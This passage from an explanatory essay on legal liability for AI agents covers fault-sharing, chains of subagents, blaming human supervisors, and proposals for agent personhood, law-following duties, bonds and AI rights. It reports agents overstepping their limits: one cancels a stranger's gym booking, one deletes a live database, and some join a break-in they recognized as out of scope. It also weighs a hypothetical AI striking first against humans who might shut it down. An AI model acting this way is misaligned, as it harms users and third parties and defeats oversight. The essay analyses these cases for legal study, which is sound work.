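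The division of fault can also affect punitive damages. Tesla claimed that a pretrial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, which would have reduced its total bill to about $170 million. The victims' lawyers said the limit was a multiple of the whole $129 million, in which case the jury's award was well within it.

The case also shows how much depends on logs. According to the Washington Post, Tesla said for years that it did not have some key data from the crash. The victims' lawyers then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. Without that data, the jury would have had much weaker evidence of what Autopilot had detected before the crash.

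A jury in an AI agent case would divide fault in much the same way. Only people and organizations can owe damages, so the jury could not assign any share to the agent and would have to divide all the fault among the developer, the deployer, the user and perhaps the victim. Nobody has a formula for this, but jurors usually compare how careless each party was and how much it contributed to the harm.

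The rules for dividing liability differ between jurisdictions. English law generally makes everyone responsible for the same damage liable for all of it (joint and several liability), and lets them recover contributions from each other. The EU's revised product liability directive does the same for companies liable for the same damage. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses but not to pain and suffering. That rule would suit victims of agents in California, because most have lost money or data. Where one party is a small startup and another is a large developer, joint and several liability may determine whether the victim gets anything.

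Joint and several liability can also be unfair, because a developer that was 5% at fault might have to pay for everything if a reckless deployer has gone bankrupt. Some US states therefore make a party liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault exceeds a threshold, often 50%. That is a reasonable compromise for ordinary accidents, but it would leave many victims uncompensated when the fault is divided into small shares along a long supply chain.

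**Contracts** can change who finally pays. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's liability. For example, a deployer might agree to repay a developer for any damages the developer owes because of the deployer's use of its model. The victim can still sue the developer, but if a jury puts 40% of the fault on the developer, the deployer may end up paying that share as well as its own.

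Interface points out that deployers often bear too much of the burden because they have less bargaining power. The effect on safety may be worse than the unfairness. When deployers indemnify the developer, the developer can lose its financial reason to fix a model that only it can retrain, at least until deployers refuse to sign or run out of money.

### Chains of agents

An agent can pass part of its job to other agents, which may belong to different companies. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not ask for this, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

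Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph of how each person, company and AI system influenced the outcome. Courts would also examine how an agent pursued its goals, what it could predict, and what safeguards it had, as indirect evidence of the choices of the people behind it. This could help a judge organize complicated evidence. If CreatorBot had no limit on copying, for instance, the graph would lead back to whoever decided to leave it out. But the graph cannot show how much of the blame that person deserves.

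Every handover from one agent to another needs its own record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when one agent asks another to delete a file, for example, the log should show which agent asked, what it asked for, what authority it presented, the time, and what happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping these records consistent across companies. A victim could sensibly start with that party, since it can see more of the chain of handovers than anyone else.

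Permissions should narrow as a task passes down the chain of agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes cryptographic credentials that prevent an agent from giving its subagents more authority than it has. If a company chose not to use them and a subagent exceeded the original permission, a court could reasonably assign the company a larger share of the fault.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) offers a simpler rule, the "Downstream Principle". Whoever receives something from another party is responsible for accepting it and for what they do with it. An agent does not have to follow a model's suggestion, so responsibility passes from the model to the agent and ends with the agent's owner. The rule is sensible for a company that can test and reject what it receives, but much harsher on someone like Bird, who could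 not reject the cancellation because he learned of it afterwards.

People in groups sometimes assume somebody else will deal with a problem, and the same could happen in a team of agents. If one agent writes a program and another tests it, for example, each might leave the security check to the other. A company could guard against this by making one agent responsible for safety checks. Assigning that role would not relieve the company of liability, but if the precaution was cheap and the company skipped it, a victim could use that as evidence of negligence.

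Freely released models make every step harder. The OpenClaw software ran on Bird's own device, but the Claude model behind it ran on servers outside his control, so there was at least one other place to look for records. If he had used a downloaded model, the only evidence might have been on his computer and in the gym's system. He could also have removed any identifier. If a jury in a state like Florida assigned most of the fault to an unknown user of such a model, the victim would never collect that share.

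### The person who was supposed to be watching

When something goes wrong with an automated system, the nearest human often gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company that made it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot abruptly handed control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

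Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, is a more difficult case. On 18 March 2018, it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but investigators found she had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash.

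The NTSB also criticized Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, reduced the crew from two operators to one, and done too little to check that operators were paying attention.

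In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly responsible, because watching the road was her job and she had time to do it. But Uber's decisions had made it more likely that an operator's inattention would kill someone, and she was the only person the state prosecuted.

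Experiments suggest that Uber should have expected lapses of attention. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually reliable. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists assessed 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Supervising several agents for hours is harder than reading one image at a time, as these radiologists did, and people are bad at catching every error, even if a company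 relies on them to do so.

### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for the way a car drives while it is driving itself. A car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and make sure the car is insured. If the car asks them to take over, it must give them enough time, and it must be able to cope safely if they do not respond. Once that time has passed, they are responsible for the driving again.

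A company must take responsibility for each authorized car. Interface describes the manufacturer or software developer as directly liable for driving offenses, but the 2024 act mostly works through regulatory penalties, such as fines and the loss of authorization. Companies also commit a crime if they withhold or misstate important safety information. Under a 2018 act, the car's insurer compensates an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim does not have to sue a software company. The government aims to have the 2024 act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

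Interface would apply similar thinking to AI agents, using five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the two lowest levels. Liability would begin to shift toward developers at the next two, and they would bear more of it at the highest. The principle that liability should follow control is sound, but an agent's level of autonomy is only a rough guide to who has control. Users of highly autonomous agents still decide which accounts to connect, and an agent may ask for approval of one step and carry out the next on its own.

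More importantly, the British act protects users because a regulator has first decided that the car is safe without supervision. No regulator has decided this about general-purpose agents, so giving their users the same protection would assume a level of safety that nobody has established.

### When it is fair to blame a supervisor

A supervisor has enough control to be fairly blamed if they could see what the agent was doing or about to do, knew enough to recognize the danger, had time to react, and had the power to stop it. They must also have known that this was their job, and an ordinary person must have been able to do it for as long as the employer required. If any of these conditions is missing, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the arrangement.

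It would be unfair to blame a person watching the PocketOS agent for failing to react within nine seconds, but fair to blame them for giving the agent such a powerful token, if that was their decision. Someone who has to approve hundreds of routine requests has little opportunity to judge each one, but would deserve more blame for approving a clearly labeled request to delete a live database.

OpenAI's on-call staff had a better opportunity to intervene in June 2026, when they learned of the improvised message board. They had time and could have recommended stopping the run. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew about the danger and what OpenAI had told them to look for. If the company had given them no reason to treat the message board as a warning, the people who wrote the instructions would bear more of the responsibility.

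## Proposals to place duties on the agent itself

Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, explained the basic difficulty with the fitness-class case to ABC News: "Only a legal person can be liable at law" (quoted in The Next Web). Some legislators and scholars have therefore asked whether the law should deal with the agent directly. People often confuse three ways of doing this: making the agent a legal person, as companies are; giving it legal duties without making it a person; and assembling a set of obligations, and perhaps a few rights, to suit each kind of agent.

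### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed *Civil law rules on robotics*, a non-binding resolution, by 451 votes to 138. It asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, a compensation fund and a public register. According to Pinsent Masons' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, the resolution also raised the idea of a specific legal status for robots "in the long run". The most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" that had to pay for the damage they caused.

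In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission that no existing kind of legal personality suits a robot. A robot with the status of a human being could claim human rights such as dignity and fair pay, and one with the status of a company would need people to represent and direct it. The signatories also thought that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. That objection now looks weaker, but the other two do not depend on how capable robots are. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

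The idea came up again in July 2025 in *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform. The commission called granting AI legal personality "perhaps radical", according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. It was not sure that any current system was advanced enough to justify legal personality, but it expected people to consider the option more often as AI improved. The commission stresses on its *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* page that the paper contains no proposals for reform.

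Some US states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from the legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah told its courts and agencies in 2024 not to recognize AI as a legal person. Utah's ban also covers plants, bodies of water and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further. It would prevent AI systems from owning property or managing companies, and would make their owners or users responsible for harm. These bans do not obviously prevent a legislature from giving agents duties without personhood.

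### What an agent would need to resemble a company

Supporters of legal personality for AI usually point to companies, which are artificial but can still be held responsible for what they do. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) reports that, according to the Law Commission, legal personality involves owning property, owing obligations, making contracts, and suing and being sued. But a company can be held responsible largely because it is registered and has assets and managers, and an AI agent would need some equivalent of each.

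Registration is the easiest feature of companies to copy for agents. An English company has a number and an official address, so anyone with a complaint knows whom to name and where to send the papers. A government could register agents too, but each entry, like an agent's ID, would have to refer to a particular running agent and not to its model.

Legal personality would not give an agent assets to pay damages, so an owner could use an underfunded agent to avoid liability. If a business registered 500 agents as separate persons and gave each of them $100, a victim who won a $2 million claim against one agent could collect only $100. Company law already allows something close to this. Someone can form an English company with a single £1 share, and in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords held that a boot manufacturer owed nothing to the unpaid creditors of a company he controlled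 almost completely.

Lawmakers could protect victims by requiring each agent to hold a minimum amount of money or by keeping the owner liable alongside it. But if the owner stays fully liable, victims have little reason to sue the agent, and the agent's legal personality adds almost nothing.

The most serious problem with placing duties on an agent itself is that it makes its own decisions, so it has no directors for a court to question, disqualify or imprison. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law makes companies behave partly by controlling the people who run them. Under Delaware law, directors breach their duty to a company if they deliberately have it break the law, and they must also watch for lawbreaking by others. US courts can ban some offenders from running public companies and can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law.

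If a government required every incorporated agent to have a human director, the result would be a company that owns some software, which anyone can already set up. Without a human director, the agent would lack the main check on a company's conduct. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing US law might already allow a company with no human in charge, if someone formed a limited liability company, bound it to follow a program's decisions and then left it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept such a company, and many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for some time. Xu (2026) wants agents to act independently in markets, but accepts in *The Agent Economy* that an incorporated agent still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

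### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating an AI agent as a "legal actor" without making it a legal person. The law would attribute actions to the agent and impose duties on it, even if it had no rights. They write that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but that it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it. Because agents can read laws and adjust their behavior, they argue, the law should require them to do so.

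To put the proposal into practice, developers would design "law-following" agents that obey their users within the law but refuse to break it even when told to. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and avoid crimes only when they expect to get caught. Developers have already taken some steps in this direction. For example, OpenAI's published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws.

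Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spain, where the law recognizes some entities without legal personality. An unsettled inheritance can owe tax there, for instance, which shows that the law can impose duties on something that is not a person. But an inheritance has property and people who deal with the tax office for it, so the precedent does not show that software could meet such duties by itself.

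Where a law requires a state of mind, courts might infer an agent's knowledge from the information someone gave it, or its intent from its instructions and written reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest the simpler approach of training an agent never to make false statements to get someone's money. A developer can use this to get its agent to obey the law against deceptive sales without settling whether software can really intend to deceive.

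They think the case is strongest for agents that do government work. Immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits, and fear of prison won't make an agent hesitate when it is ordered to do something illegal. They would require tests showing that an agent follows the law before the government could use it in a high-stakes role. They are less sure what to require of private companies, and suggest that developers might at least disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

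### How an agent would judge what is legal

A lack of legal knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note how quickly OpenAI's models improved at law school exams: the best grade for GPT-3.5 in 2022 was a B, while o3 got several A+ grades in 2025. But knowing that an act is wrong does not always stop an agent. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was out of scope.

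Even a law-abiding agent needs a way to handle doubtful cases. If it relied on its own interpretation, it might reach a conclusion that no court would share, and every copy of it might act on that conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues' original article discusses an alternative in which the agent predicts what a court would decide. The prediction would have to leave out the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, since none of these makes an act legal. Prediction works poorly for rules that rarely reach a court, including many that bind government departments.

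The cancelled gym reservation shows how hard it can be to predict a court's decision. One Australian federal offense covers unauthorized changes to data that an access control protects. The gym's system required a login but did not check whether users were cancelling their own reservations, so lawyers could argue about whether an access control protected the reservation. An agent that acted whenever it thought a court would probably acquit might have gone ahead. A better rule would be for the agent to ask the user, or not act, when the law is unclear and the act would affect a stranger.

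Another problem is deciding whose law applies when an agent works across borders. Andrew Bird was in Melbourne, Anthropic is in San Francisco, and a booking service may keep its data in a third country. An agent that had to obey the law of every country its work touched could write only what the most repressive of them allowed. If it followed only the user's law, a criminal could choose a country with weak laws or lie about where they were.

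O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to a core of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, which would avoid many conflicts between countries' laws. Australia and the United States, for example, have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that requires members to criminalize intentional illegal access to computers. It would be sensible to start by having agents follow such shared rules everywhere, then add the law of the place where an action takes effect. Countries would still disagree about matters like speech or gambling, and developers would have to settle some of these differences country by country.

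Agents probably should not enforce every law perfectly, because people tolerate much minor lawbreaking and legislators write some rules expecting officials to use discretion. Workshop participants discussed research on what would happen if automated systems suddenly enforced all of Europe's privacy rules, and worried that rarely enforced rules would have unintended effects. Having millions of agents accept the same interpretation of a law is also dangerous, because one judge's unusual ruling could change how all of them behave overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over interpretation to a randomly chosen panel of judges.

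### When a law-following agent gets it wrong

An overly cautious agent may refuse to do something lawful, such as helping a tenant withhold rent where the law allows it. The user loses time but can usually find help elsewhere. An agent that misses a legal problem may harm someone else, who will then want compensation.

O'Keefe and colleagues would place duties on people. They mention several possibilities, such as requiring a developer to take reasonable care to make its agent law-following, or holding a company strictly liable for deploying one that is not. They do not propose to change existing liability rules or to have the agent pay. The duties they describe punish bad design, so if a well-designed agent made an honest mistake about the law, the developer could say that it had done its duty, and the victim would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

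Duties on the agent might still help the victim by making the company that uses the agent vicariously liable. O'Keefe and colleagues note that vicarious liability requires a wrong by the agent. If a statute gave agents duties, breaching one could count as that wrong, and the company would then pay for it much as it pays for an employee's wrongs. This may be the proposal's most useful legal consequence, and it does not require the agent to own anything.

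Some workshop participants objected that discussing an agent's duties could draw attention away from its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users should have their own duty to make sure the agent obeys the law. That answers the objection only if legislators enact both sets of duties, because a company could easily support duties that fall only on software.

Others thought that an agent with duties would also need some rights. A court could hardly rule fairly on whether an agent had broken the law if nobody could defend it or appeal on its behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this in their report on the workshop, though they expect agents to need far fewer rights than most legal persons. In practice, the company that would have to pay already has a good reason to defend the agent's conduct.

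### Ships, rivers and agents without owners

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, so an agent need not be either a full person or a mere thing. One kind of agent might, for instance, be able to make contracts and suffer penalties without having the right to vote, and without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious.

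One model for these proposals comes from maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, a court can have the ship itself arrested, and can sell it if nobody pays. The ship has this legal status mainly so that others can make claims against it. The other model is New Zealand's Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. After they had struggled for more than a century, the river became a legal person in 2017, mainly so that people would look after it.

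Leibo and colleagues apply the ship model to an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. A court could instead seize the agent's money or order its software to stop. This requires what they call an address, a stable way to identify the agent and impose consequences on it, such as an entry in a public register or a cryptographic identity.

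The case for treating an agent as a defendant is strongest when it has no owner, because nobody can then use the agent to avoid their own liability. The comparison with ships is still limited, because a ship is valuable, hard to copy and must eventually enter a port. An agent may have spent its money before the hearing, and its software may be running in several countries. Courts would probably have to act through the companies that host its servers or hold its funds. Lawmakers should also ask why anyone may launch an agent that can outlive its owner without naming a successor, since requiring one would prevent much of the problem.

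### Agents that put up collateral

An agent could pay penalties from money set aside in advance. Xu proposes that agents hold digital currency and make deals through smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. One agent deposits its payment with the program, another does the work, and the program releases the money once it receives proof that the work is complete. Agents with no savings could stake their reputation, a score based on past jobs that would fall if they broke a promise.

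The deposit works well when two parties have agreed on a task and software can check the result. It does not protect strangers who never made an agreement. To protect them, an agent would have to post a bond that anyone it harmed could claim against, and a person would have to judge each claim.

The bond would also have to be large enough. An agent, or an owner directing it, gains by cheating when

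G > p × S

where G is the gain, p is the chance of getting caught and S is the amount at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that cheating would earn $1,000 and people detect one case in four. The stake would have to be at least $4,000. A good reputation counts toward S only if the agent would lose future work without it, and an agent that can start again under a new name for nothing has little to lose.

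An agent could be covered by compulsory insurance, as a company can be. Its register entry would list the policy number, and victims could claim directly from the insurer. Someone other than the agent would still pay for any bond or insurance policy. If the owner pays, the owner has a reason to supervise the agent, which may matter more than any effect on the agent itself.

### Penalties, copies and deletion

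It is unclear whether an agent that owned money would care about losing it. A fine does not change a model's settings, so the agent would probably behave the same way the next day unless its developer trained it on the case. The prospect of a fine might still influence an agent that knew about it. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a bond at risk. Xu writes that nobody can shame an agent into compliance, or meaningfully imprison or fine it.

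Copying makes agents even harder to punish. If a court shut down an agent for breaking into a server, the owner could start an identical copy under another name the same afternoon, and thousands of other copies with the same behavior would still be running. Deleting an agent might also destroy its records before the victim could get them.

Leibo and colleagues can answer part of this objection, because they would assign obligations to long-running agents that keep their memories, not to the underlying models. A regulator could also tie each registration to a verified owner, so that a replacement would inherit the old agent's debts. But to stop the bad behavior in every copy, a court would have to either shut all of them down, which would punish many users who had done nothing wrong, or put the duty on the developer.

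### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, start with rights rather than duties. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that people would be safer if advanced AI systems had some private-law rights, mainly to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. They have in mind future systems with goals of their own that conflict with human goals.

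If AI systems have no rights, people and AI systems each have reason to strike first. People might shut down or retrain a system they do not trust, and the system might try to disable them first. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Rights would let the two sides trade, which might raise the value of peace to each side from 3 to 6. Neither would then gain by attacking a peaceful partner, although each would still attack if it expected an attack.

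So rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it. The AI system has to believe that people will honor its property rights and value future trade enough to give up what it could take now. Trade also stops being attractive if the system can eventually produce everything it wants without human help, and property would make a hostile system more powerful. The argument is therefore most useful as a plan for a world where developers have failed to align their systems. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise describe such proposals as a possible alternative if law-following AI does not arrive in time.

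### Personhood and moral standing

People might take an agent's legal personality as evidence that it has feelings, though it would not be. A company can own a building as a legal person, yet no one thinks it can suffer. Leibo and colleagues warn that designers can exploit the human tendency to treat AI systems as people, especially with companions built to form emotional bonds. Legal personality would help companies that sell such companions exploit this tendency.

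If some future agents have interests that matter morally, giving them duties but no rights would wrong them. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slavery is the historical example of people having legal duties without rights, and they reject it as a model. They leave open whether AI could ever deserve legal protection. Leibo and colleagues try to avoid the question by asking only which obligations are useful. That approach is reasonable for deciding who pays for a deleted database, but if an agent could suffer, usefulness to people would not justify ignoring its suffering.

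### The fitness class under each proposal

If Bird's agent had been a legal person, the customer who lost her place could have sued it, but it would have had no money to pay her. Bird might have been better protected than he is now, because he could have argued that the agent alone was responsible. A rule that kept him liable would remove that danger, but it would also remove most of the reason to sue the agent.

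A law-following agent might still have booked classes too far ahead, since breaking a gym's booking rule is not normally a crime. But it should have stopped before cancelling a stranger's reservation. An instruction from the user might also have stopped it. The Next Web reports that Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, now tells his agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. A duty built into the agent would protect strangers even when the user had not thought to give such an instruction. If the agent broke that duty, a statute could make Bird answer for it as he might for a human assistant, though such a rule seems better suited to businesses than to someone running an errand.

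A tailored bundle could have required the agent to identify itself to the gym and post a small bond, perhaps $50, for anyone whose booking it disturbed. The customer could then have received some compensation without going to court. But the gym's software would have had to require the bond, and it lacked even a simpler check. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would have changed nothing, because the agent was trying to do what Bird wanted and was not in conflict with anyone.

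A duty to tell the displaced customer that she had lost her place would have helped her most. The agent told Bird during their conversation which account it had removed, but according to The Next Web, nobody appears to have contacted her.
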